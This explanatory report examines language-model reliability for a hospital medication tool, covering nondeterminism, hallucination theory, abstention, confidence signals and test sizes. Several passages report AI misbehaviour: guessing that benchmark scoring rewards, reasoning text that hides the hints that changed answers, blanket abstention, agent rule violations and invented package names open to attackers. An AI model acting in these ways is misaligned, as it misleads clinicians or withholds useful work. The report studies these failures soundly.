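The provider may also change the model or the software around it, and sometimes announces the change. For example, OpenAI wrote in its changelog that GPT-6.2 alters how one of its interfaces preserves earlier reasoning when an application edits the start of a conversation. A hospital that switched to this model without reading the changelog could send the same messages as before but give the model different context.

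Other changes are accidental, such as those caused by three faults that affected Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025. One of them, starting on 5 August, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer prompts. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, but a routine change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later requests in the same exchange were likely to go there too.

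Another fault, which began on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. This caused mistakes that are easy to notice, such as Thai or Chinese characters in answers to some users' English questions and syntax errors in some generated code.

The remaining fault was less visible. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and an error in a compiler (the program that translates code for the processor) sometimes made the method drop the most probable one. In the medication example, this would remove "5" and leave "10" with a probability of 75% and "50" with 25%. The list would look normal. The error appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

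Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the degradation that users were reporting. The company says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it relied too heavily on noisy tests. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that went wrong. A user who tested Claude in July could not have known that the results no longer applied, because the model's name had not changed.

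### Measuring the reliability of agents

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) contains the broadest measurements of how this variation affects agents. The Princeton University team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 research tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve web browsing and files, and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature 0 where that setting was available.

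The team borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- Consistency is whether repeated runs give the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar resources.
- Robustness is whether performance holds up when a tool fails, a data format changes or somebody rewords the request.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success.
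- Safety is how often the agent breaks a rule, such as refunding the wrong amount, and how serious the result is.

The overall score averages the first three. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%.

For consistency of outcome, they calculate the share of runs that succeeded on each task, p, and then average this value over all tasks:

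consistency = (2p − 1)²

A task that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and so does a task that fails in all five. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks therefore scores 1, while one that solves every task three times out of five scores 0.04, even though both succeed 60% of the time. An engineer can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but can't do this with the second because it may fail on any task. With only five runs, an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would score about 0.2 on average, so low scores need careful interpretation. An early version of the paper contained a mistake in this calculation, so figures quoted from it may be out of date.

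Over 24 months of new models, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on the research tasks. Outcome consistency remained low for all 15 models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. Most agents still performed well when tools failed, but some did noticeably worse when the team reworded the instructions without changing their meaning.

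Calibration improved clearly in recent models, especially Anthropic's. But on the research tasks, the models did not get better at assigning lower confidence to the tasks they failed, and some of the newest got worse. An agent can therefore estimate its average success rate accurately and still give the user no useful warning that it may fail a particular task.

These results cover only two benchmarks, one of which had just 26 usable tasks, and one set of supporting software for each. Another language model judged the safety violations. Reasoning models do not let users set the temperature, so their runs include ordinary random sampling and are harder to compare with those of the older models. Web pages can also change between runs. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and later models may be more consistent. Still, accuracy and consistency improved at different rates,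 which is a good reason to measure both.

### Repeatable answers can be wrong, and varied ones can help

Qin and colleagues call a system deterministic if, for a fixed model and configuration, the same prompt and initial sampler state always give exactly the same scores. They note that such a system may still produce the wrong output. For example, a program that printed 50 mg for every patient, regardless of what the patient needed, would meet their definition.

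In the earlier example of 100 records that the model can't tell apart, always writing "5" is right for 80 patients and wrong for 20. The tool does this at temperature 0 with repeatable arithmetic. At temperature 1 it would be right only about 67% of the time (0.80² + 0.15² + 0.05²), so greedy decoding is better for producing a single draft. But if a pharmacist reruns the request to check one of the 20 wrong lists, the tool gives the same wrong dose again, which can look like confirmation.

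Sampling several drafts can expose the uncertainty. If the tool writes five drafts for one of these records at temperature 1, the chance that all five have the same dose is about 33%. In the other 67% of cases, at least two drafts disagree, so the pharmacist knows to check the original record. For a clear record, where the model gives "5" a probability of 0.99, all five drafts agree about 95% of the time. The method fails if the model gives a wrong dose a high probability or if tuning has made its answers alike.

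Variation is even more valuable when a program can check the results. If each attempt at a piece of code has an independent 80% chance of being right, at least one of five attempts is right 99.97% of the time, and a developer with a good set of tests can pick it out. All five are right only 33% of the time, and that figure is more relevant to a hospital that acts on whichever answer it gets, because it needs every answer to be right.

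Rabanser and colleagues make a similar point about brainstorming, where an agent that gives the same ideas every time is of little use. An engineer listing ways a pump could fail should probably welcome different lists from different runs and merge them. But the final hazard analysis should stay the same until somebody deliberately changes it.

### Small errors over many steps

An agent that updates a medication chart might take 20 steps: find the record, read each medicine, look up its limits, compare the doses and enter the results. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is

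0.99²⁰ = 0.82

Nearly one chart in five would contain at least one error. At 95% per step, only 36% of charts would be free of errors.

Errors are rarely independent in practice. With an average error rate of 1% per step, the share of charts without errors could be as high as 99% if the errors all fall on the same few difficult patients, or as low as 80% if each falls on a different patient. The independent case is therefore close to the worst one. Agents do worse than this calculation suggests because one mistake can affect every later step. A wrong patient number at step 1 enters the prompt for step 2, and the agent may then carry out the remaining 19 steps correctly but on the wrong chart.

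Agents can also correct their own errors, and developers can add checks. If a check after each step catches and repairs nine errors out of ten, the error rate per step falls to 0.1% and the chance of a correct chart rises to 98%. A single check at the end can work as well if it compares the chart with the record, but it comes too late to stop a prescription that an earlier step has already sent to the pharmacy.

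For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues argue that the reliability an agent needs depends on its autonomy. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant if a person reviews its work, but unacceptable if nobody does.

### What to fix and what to log

If everyone has to see the same medication list, the simplest solution is to generate it once, have a pharmacist approve it, and save it. The hospital needs repeatable generation mainly to investigate errors and to compare versions of the tool.

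When a model runs on a provider's servers, the user controls only part of the process. OpenAI's documentation for its seed setting says that outputs will "mostly" be identical if the seed, the other settings and a code called the system fingerprint all match. The fingerprint identifies the combination of model and server configuration, and may change a few times a year. Microsoft warns users of the same feature that some variation is not uncommon even when everything matches. A hospital that runs an open model on its own machines can take over most of the tasks in the provider's column of this table, but it then has to do that work itself.

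| Source of variation | What the user can fix | What only the provider can fix | What to log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Temperature, top-p and seed, where the model allows them; the output format | Whether these settings exist and work | All settings, and whether the service accepted them |
| Arithmetic | Little, except by repeating the request to see how far answers vary | Batch-invariant software, number precision and type of processor | The system fingerprint, if there is one, and the time |
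| Wording | A fixed template for requests and standing instructions | Any text the provider adds to the prompt | The complete prompt, not only what the user typed |
| Retrieval and tools | Approved, dated documents; lookups in the hospital's own code | Search tools that the provider runs | The passages and their versions; each tool call and its result |
| Model and serving software | A dated version of the model, where the provider offers one | Routing, compilers, updates and notice of changes | The exact model name, the platform and the date |

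The log should also include the output, any reasoning text the service returned and every correction a pharmacist made. It will contain patient data, so it needs the same protection as the medical record.

The time and platform are easy to leave out of a record, but they can matter. Anthropic's misrouting peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on its own service, 0.18% on Amazon's and less than 0.0004% on Google's. A hospital that had recorded when and on which platform it generated each list could have found the ones at risk within minutes of reading the company's account, instead of having to recheck every list from August and September.

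## False outputs that look correct, and whether the model can signal them

A repeatable medication list can still be wrong in more than one way. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use a common division of hallucinations into factuality errors, which conflict with the facts, and faithfulness errors, which conflict with the supplied documents or instructions. An output can contain either error without the other. Suppose a doctor prescribed 50 mg and a clerk typed 5 into the record. A draft with "50" is correct but unfaithful to the record, while a draft with "5" matches the record and is wrong. Comparing the list with the record would therefore flag the correct dose and miss the clerk's error.

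Omissions are harder to find. If the medication list leaves out a blood thinner, every remaining line can still be correct, and a pharmacist who checks each line against the record will find nothing wrong. To notice the gap, the pharmacist has to go through the record line by line and look for each drug on the list. Most published hallucination rates come from short questions with one answer, so they don't measure omissions.

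### Why training produces false facts

A model learns mistakes that are in its data, but false outputs would occur even with perfect data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove this by comparing two tasks, generating valid text and recognising it. In the recognition task, half the examples are valid texts from the training distribution and half are random plausible errors. Any language model can do this task if a program labels a text "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem states that a model that does badly at recognition must also generate errors:

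error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution.

For example, suppose users ask equally often about the birthdays of 100 people. The model has learned 80 of the birthdays, and for the other 20 people it gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the program wrongly rejects the correct date for all 20. Correct dates make up half of the recognition examples, so the misclassification rate is 10%. With δ at zero, the theorem gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 10% − 1/364, or 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%.

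The proof starts from the training distribution, where 20% of the probability belongs to correct dates that fall below the threshold. A calibrated model must therefore also put 20% of its own probability below the threshold. Very little of this can go to the correct dates, because none of them gets more than 1/364, so nearly all the rest must go to wrong dates. Training with cross-entropy loss keeps δ small. If scaling the probabilities of all the texts above the threshold by the same factor would lower the loss, further training would tend to make that change.

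For arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues estimate a minimum error rate from the training data. They use Alan Turing's idea that the share of a sample made up of items that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next draw will be something new. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, they expect a model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts before tuning. The errors are mainly on facts missing from the data, and the number of facts that appear once indicates how many are missing. Country capitals appear so often that the theorem gives no useful minimum for them. The minimum should likewise be lower for doses of common medicines than for doses of rare ones.

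The 20% figure omits correction terms, the largest of which is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. These terms lower the guaranteed minimum to about 8% for a million examples of birthdays and about 18% for 100 million. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, distinguishes whether a calibrated model must hallucinate from how often it does. A proof that the rate is above zero would matter little to a hospital if the rate were one in a billion.

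False outputs can have causes other than missing facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 in ten trials how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as tokens such as "D" and "EEP", which makes counting letters awkward. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly answered 1.

### How a model can escape the theorem

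The minimum error rate applies to base models, meaning foundation models before tuning. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does well-formed sums with a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. The theorem counts "I don't know" as valid, so this system makes no errors. It avoids them by having a large δ, since it outputs "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in ordinary text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain, but that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions cannot be answered.

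This is consistent with the earlier point that losing calibration in tuning is a fault, because the two points concern different probabilities. A tuned model should depart from the frequencies in its training text, where people seldom write "I don't know", but when it answers, its stated confidence should still match how often it is right. The theorem therefore explains where false facts come from, but does not set a minimum error rate for a finished product.

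### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist despite tuning because of the way developers grade models. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore scores 0.05 points on average, while abstaining scores 0. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. Developers use these scores to choose data, methods and models, so they end up selecting models that guess.

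In the *Nature* version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, but o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy.

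Their remedy is to tell the model the penalty for errors in the question itself. A right answer earns 1, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence above which answering is worthwhile. For t = 0.9, the penalty is 0.9/0.1, or 9 points. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − 9 × (1 − p)

which is zero at p = 0.9. In the medication example, the model gives "5" a probability of 0.80. If that probability is accurate, writing "5" has an expected score of 0.80 − 1.80 = −1.00, and the tool should instead leave the dose blank and send the pharmacist to the record. At 95% the expected score is +0.50. Somebody still has to choose t, and the right value depends on the harm. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up expansion of an acronym costs less than a false capacity limit for an elevator.

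They tried such rules on four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more as the penalty rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, while a program that abstained on every question would have scored zero.

Small open models respond even less to the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With the rule for t = 0.75 in the prompt, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it fell by 0.8 percentage points. A hospital that adds "answer only if you are at least 90% sure" to a tool's standing instructions may therefore get more abstentions, but the remaining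 answers may not be 90% reliable.

### Where hallucination rates stand

The company Artificial Analysis publishes one of the broadest current comparisons. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original test of 6,000 short questions in six fields, including health, law and software engineering. The models receive no documents or search tools, and the prompt tells them that abstaining is better than a wrong answer. Another model then grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination rate is

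incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports the share of a model's non-correct responses that were wrong answers. On 1 November 2026, the lowest rate was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Because the rate excludes correct answers, a model that answers 60% of questions correctly and has a rate of 4% is wrong on 4% of the other 40%, or 1.6% of all questions. It declines or partly answers the remaining 38.4%.

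Argon probably answers fewer than 60% of the questions correctly. The test's net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, and the top three models score 54, 48 and 46. Because Argon is not among them and has a rate of 4%, its accuracy must be below 50%. The last column of the table below shows similar calculations for several models.

| Model | Test version | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
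|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | November 2025 | 16% | 26% | 22% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | about 59% | 11% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | v1.1 | under 50% | 4% | 2% to 4% |

A buyer needs to know both a model's accuracy and its hallucination rate. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a low hallucination rate for its time but gave more wrong answers than right ones. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the same accuracy, but GPT-5 gave wrong answers to ten more questions in every hundred.

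The two versions of the test are not directly comparable. Artificial Analysis removed questions that no longer separated the best models, and says that this alone lowers most models' scores on v1.1. The rise in the best net score from 4.8 to 54 therefore very likely reflects a real improvement. Even so, no model has an accuracy above 68% on v1.1, so the most accurate one still fails to recall about a third of these facts without looking them up.

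A low rate can also come from excessive caution. A program that abstained on all 6,000 questions would have a rate of 0%, and its net score of 0 would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the launch paper. Argon's 4% also doesn't predict how often it would get a dose wrong when the patient's record is in the prompt, because that is a different task.

### Departures from a supplied source

A tool that works from documents can still fail when they don't contain the answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) products for this by asking questions that fall into gaps in the supplied material. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −4 and an abstention 0, so answering raises the expected score only above 80% confidence. A product that was right on 70% of questions, was wrong on 20% and abstained on 10% would average 0.70 − 0.80 = −0.10 per question. The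 products do not receive the scoring rule, so the test measures how they behave as sold.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured the same weakness in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used three sets of questions, two of which include a text that may not contain the answer. Before the model wrote anything, they compared its highest score for a token that would start an answer with its highest score for one that would start an abstention. On average, the answer token scored higher on 27% of the unanswerable questions (11% to 41% across models), and the abstention token scored higher on 32% of the answerable ones. The higher-scoring option matched what the model then wrote in about 98% of cases.

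For longer documents, Artificial Analysis runs a version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, with 120 private tasks. Graders check each document against its sources and give no credit for a task if they find even one material hallucination. This rule would also suit discharge summaries, because accurate information elsewhere in a summary does not make up for an invented allergy.

In speech recognition, the source is the recording. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's Whisper on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, and 38% of these inventions were harmful in themselves, for example because they described violence. Inventions were more common for speakers with long pauses, which fits the mechanism described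 earlier for speech decoders. These results date from 2023 and are weak evidence of the rate in current products. At a rate of 1% per segment, a consultation of 100 independent segments would have a 63% chance of containing at least one invention.

Generated code can refer to software packages that do not exist. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) tested 16 models on 576,000 generated code samples. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models were invented, and at least 21.7% of those named by open models. An attacker can register an invented name and publish malicious code under it, which the next engineer to follow the model's suggestion will install. These models are now old, but for any model the check is to allow only packages from an approved list. Confirming that a package exists is not enough, because an attacker may have created it.

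### Stated confidence

The simplest warning a model can give is a statement of its confidence, such as "I am 90% sure". Terven and colleagues cite earlier research that found such statements often overconfident. In the Princeton team's agent tests, described in the previous section, good average calibration did not always help to identify which tasks would fail.

Whether a model answers a question may also have little to do with the confidence it reports. Moon asked models how likely their answers were to be correct, and compared this with their decisions about whether to answer under the stated threshold. The models were only 6 percentage points more likely to answer when their reported confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. If their decisions had followed their reported confidence, the difference would have been close to 100 points.

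Developers can instead read a number from the model's probabilities. In P(True), the software shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, and takes the probability of the token "True". This number also needs calibration against questions with known answers. Moon found that applying a threshold to calibrated P(True) with ordinary code outside the model solved the problem with the stated threshold, since raising this threshold could never increase the number of answers. But when calibrated on one set of trivia questions and tested on another, this method scored worse at t = 0.75 than offering the model the words "I abstain".

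Nguyen and colleagues studied ten models and found that the components that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the result. A small network given these components' activations raised the share of correct decisions about whether to answer by 12.2 percentage points, to 81%, and cut needless abstention from 32% to 13%. The method requires access to the model's internal calculations, which most customers of commercial services do not have.

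### Disagreement between repeated answers

Answers that come from guessing tend to vary between runs. Semantic entropy, a method that Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, uses this variation. The software samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates

entropy = −Σ p × ln p

where p is each group's share of the answers. "5 mg" and "five milligrams" belong to one group. If 80% of the answers give 5 mg, 15% give 10 mg and 5% give 50 mg, the entropy is 0.61. If all of them agree, it is 0.

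Even a crude version of this check can remove many errors. In the *Nature* test, Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice and judge whether its answers were consistent. If they weren't, the system abstained. Their scores imply that Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from 28% to 9% of all questions, while its right answers fell from 71% to 61%. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% to 14%, and its right answers from 49% to 42%. The drop in right answers would have moved both models down a conventional leaderboard.

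Semantic entropy, like any method that compares repeated drafts, misses errors that occur in every run. Spracklen and colleagues reran prompts that had produced invented package names, and 43% of those names came back in all ten repeats. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, semantic entropy was close to useless for detecting unanswerable questions. Its average chance of ranking a random answerable question above a random unanswerable one was between 0.42 and 0.60, depending on the model, while guessing would give 0.50. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for a different task, spotting wrong answers to answerable questions.

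### Citations and written reasoning

A model can generate a reference token by token, like any other text, even though the reference looks like evidence that the model has consulted something. Kalai and colleagues call references a prominent source of hallucinations. This is surprising under their own theory, because publications usually appear in many places and should be well covered in the training data. They suggest that the errors occur because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

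A citation is still useful because a reader can check it. When software links to a retrieved passage, instead of letting the model write the reference, the document at least exists. The reader has to open it, though, because a real dosing guide may not support the dose it is cited for.

The working that a reasoning model writes before its answer can also mislead. Writing the letters out helped DeepSeek-R1 count them, so this text can help a model reach an answer, but it may leave out things that influenced the result. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases in which a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

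A medication tool could behave the same way. A note in the record about another patient's 50 mg dose might change the dose in the draft, while the written reasoning covers only the current patient's weight and kidney function. Both models are more than a year old, and newer ones may disclose more, but a pharmacist should still treat the reasoning as a list of claims to check. An error in it is a useful warning, but a convincing explanation is only weak evidence that the dose is right.

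### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also reward abstention during tuning. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, did this with questions from medical entrance examinations. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one lost 1, and "I don't know" earned an amount that they varied. With a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model changed as follows:

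| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, with no option to abstain | 67.5% | 32.5% | – |
| Before, with the option | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| After training | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

After training, the model gave about 22 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than the model that always answered, but also nearly 20 fewer right ones. That is an improvement if a wrong answer does at least as much harm as a right one does good. Under the penalty of 9, the total score for 100 questions would improve from −225 to −45, which is still worse than abstaining every time. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

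The reward for abstaining, r, has to be set carefully. With these scores, answering beats abstaining only if the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2, which is 65% for r = 0.3. The Qwen model was right slightly more often than this overall and continued to answer most questions. A 2-billion-parameter Granite model, which was right 47% of the time, ended up abstaining on every question. If a model with that accuracy cannot distinguish its good answers from its bad ones, always abstaining gives it the highest expected reward.

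The opposite failure occurred on open-ended mathematics problems. The Granite model hardly ever wrote "I don't know" on these problems, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward, and the model never abstained after training. Abstention can also increase by accident. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) reports that a Mistral model trained with a reward for accurate confidence abstained on 34.5% of the questions in one test. An abstention with a stated confidence of 0 received the same reward as the best-scored wrong answer.

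Terven and colleagues compared training a model, Qwen3-14B, with training a separate selector that decides whether to show each of the model's answers. Their reinforcement learning on the model produced no consistent gains. The selector learned from 8,000 of the model's answers, each marked right or wrong. On trivia questions, it showed answers to 30.9% of questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. A filter based on the model's calibrated P(True) showed answers to 20.2%, and 23.0% of those were wrong. Per 1,000 questions, the selector therefore showed about 100 more right answers than the filter, with no increase in wrong ones (roughly 45 against 46).

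Without recalibration, the selector still beat the filter on a second set of questions, but it scored below a system that never answered. A vendor's results on general medical questions may likewise not hold for one hospital's records, so the hospital would need to calibrate and test any such selector on its own cases.

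## Testing a system for a task and testing it again after changes

A vendor tests a tool on the vendor's own cases, so a hospital that wants to use the medication tool has to test it again on its own records. It can do this in seven steps:

1. State the task and its limits. "Draft medication lists from the electronic records of adult inpatients, for a pharmacist to approve" is specific enough to test. Children and scanned letters are then outside the limits, and ordinary code should block them.
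2. List the possible errors, such as a wrong dose or a missing medicine, and rank them by harm.
3. Collect a random sample of recent records and, separately, a set of deliberately hard ones, such as very long records, rare medicines and entries that contradict each other.
4. Run each case several times on the complete system, with the prompt template, documents and checks that staff will use.
5. Grade the outputs, without telling the graders which version produced them.
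6. Decide whether to use the tool, by a rule written before anyone saw the results.
7. Monitor the tool in use, and keep, retune or withdraw it.

The hospital should report results for the hard cases separately, because they can't show how often errors occur on an ordinary day.

The ranking by harm needs written definitions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), two leading models graded the importance of the same clinical details. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.18, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two models given a written scoring rubric reached 0.66, although they were a different pair and graded different details.

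Testers should also count serious errors separately, because an average can hide them. Rabanser and colleagues score the harm of an agent's violations as 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high, and average over the tasks that had a violation. If a hundred tasks each had one low-harm violation, the average would be 0.25. If one of those violations were instead a fatal overdose, the average would rise only to 0.26.

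### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the tool makes a serious error on a share q of records. The chance of seeing no serious error in N independent cases is (1 − q)^N. For q = 1% and N = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so a tool with a true rate of 1% would get through 300 cases without a serious error about one time in twenty. Testers mean this when they say that 300 clean cases show a rate below 1% with 95% confidence. In a hospital that needs 200 lists a day, a rate of 1% would still mean two serious errors a day on average.

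Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, give an approximation for the highest rate that a clean test still allows:

upper limit = ln(1/α) / N

where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence, which makes the limit about 3/N. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean cases, or 46,000 at 99% confidence. If a pharmacist needs 15 minutes to check each list, 30,000 lists take 7,500 hours.

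Showing that serious errors occur in fewer than 1% of cases takes about 300 test cases if none produces a serious error, and about 473 if one does. Nuclear engineers are stricter. After any failure in this kind of test, they correct the software and start again from zero, Bishop and Povyakalo explain. They ran 5,000 simulated emergencies on the protection software of the UK's Sizewell B power station to support a claim of less than 1 failure in 1,000 at 99% confidence.

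IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), sets failure targets for electronic safety functions at four safety integrity levels (SILs). *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* reproduces the limits below from the standard's 2010 edition. The clean (failure-free) cases and hours are the amounts needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below the upper end of each range.

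| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Clean cases | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 30 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 300 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million |

Passing all 300 test cases does not put the medication tool at SIL 2. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, notes that the standard sets these limits for safety functions, which always involve hardware, and sets no such numerical limits for software alone. The limits per demand also apply only to functions that are rarely needed, and HSE, the UK's workplace safety regulator, puts the boundary at once a year.

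The hourly limits would apply to a tool that drafts 20 lists an hour. If 1 draft in 10,000 contained a serious error, the tool would make 0.002 serious errors an hour, which is 200 times the most lenient limit. A pharmacist would catch some of these. HSE typically assumes that an operator fails to take the correct action 1 time in 10, and at best 1 time in 100. If the pharmacist missed 1 error in 10, the rate would still be 20 times that limit.

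The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for a new edition of the standard. According to IEC, its scope will include a clarification on artificial intelligence.

### Why repeated runs are not extra cases

Running 30 records ten times each doesn't give the hospital 300 independent cases. An ordinary program that fails on an input fails on it every time, so repeating the test adds no evidence. A generative model may fail on only some runs, so repeating the test does add information, but mostly about the same record.

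Suppose 5% of the hospital's records contain an old abbreviation that the model always misreads. A sample of 30 records has a 21% chance of including none of them, however often the hospital runs each one. With 300 different records, the chance is about one in five million. A standard formula gives the approximate number of independent cases that a set of repeated runs is worth:

effective cases = total runs / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

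Here m is the number of runs per record and ρ is the correlation between results on the same record. With 60 records, five runs each and ρ = 0.8, the 300 runs give about as much information as 71 independent cases. If none of the runs failed, the true failure rate could still be about 4%.

Repeated runs help find intermittent errors. If a record has a 5% chance of producing a tenfold overdose on each run, there is a 77% chance that the error won't appear in five runs, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires 59 runs. The hospital could therefore use most of its budget on new records to estimate the overall error rate, and run a few of the most dangerous cases dozens of times.

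The test cases must also match future use, and testers must look for hidden influences on the result. Ladkin describes a developer who told assessors that its software did not depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended. A hospital could switch off the tool's document search and see whether the tool reports the problem or writes a list anyway.

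The calculation also assumes that testers notice every failure. That was fairly easy for the nuclear software, because each simulated emergency should have shut down the reactor, but a medication list needs a grader to check it for errors.

### Experts, programs and models as graders

Ordinary code is the best grader for anything it can check exactly. It can compare every dose in a draft with the dose in the record, and it applies the same rule each time. But it can't judge whether a warning makes clinical sense or whether the record itself is right.

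Experts can judge both, but they are expensive and often disagree. Cohen's kappa corrects their agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two pharmacists each reject 10% of lists and agree on 90% of them. They would agree on 82% by chance (0.9² + 0.1²), so κ is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two independent clinicians judged 50 answers with a κ of 0.47, which was low partly because most answers fell into one category. If two pharmacists grade each list and a third settles disagreements, the disputed cases will also show which scoring rules are unclear.

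Many developers use another language model as the grader, giving it the output, the source and a rubric. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 healthcare studies that did this. In the studies that compared the model with human experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied considerably between tasks.

At their best, automated graders agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), an automated grader reached a κ of 0.86 against the majority vote of three physicians, on 1,296 judgements. Individual physicians averaged 0.81 against a reference based on their colleagues' judgements. Some of the criteria were ambiguous, so the paper doesn't treat this as evidence that the grader is better than the physicians.

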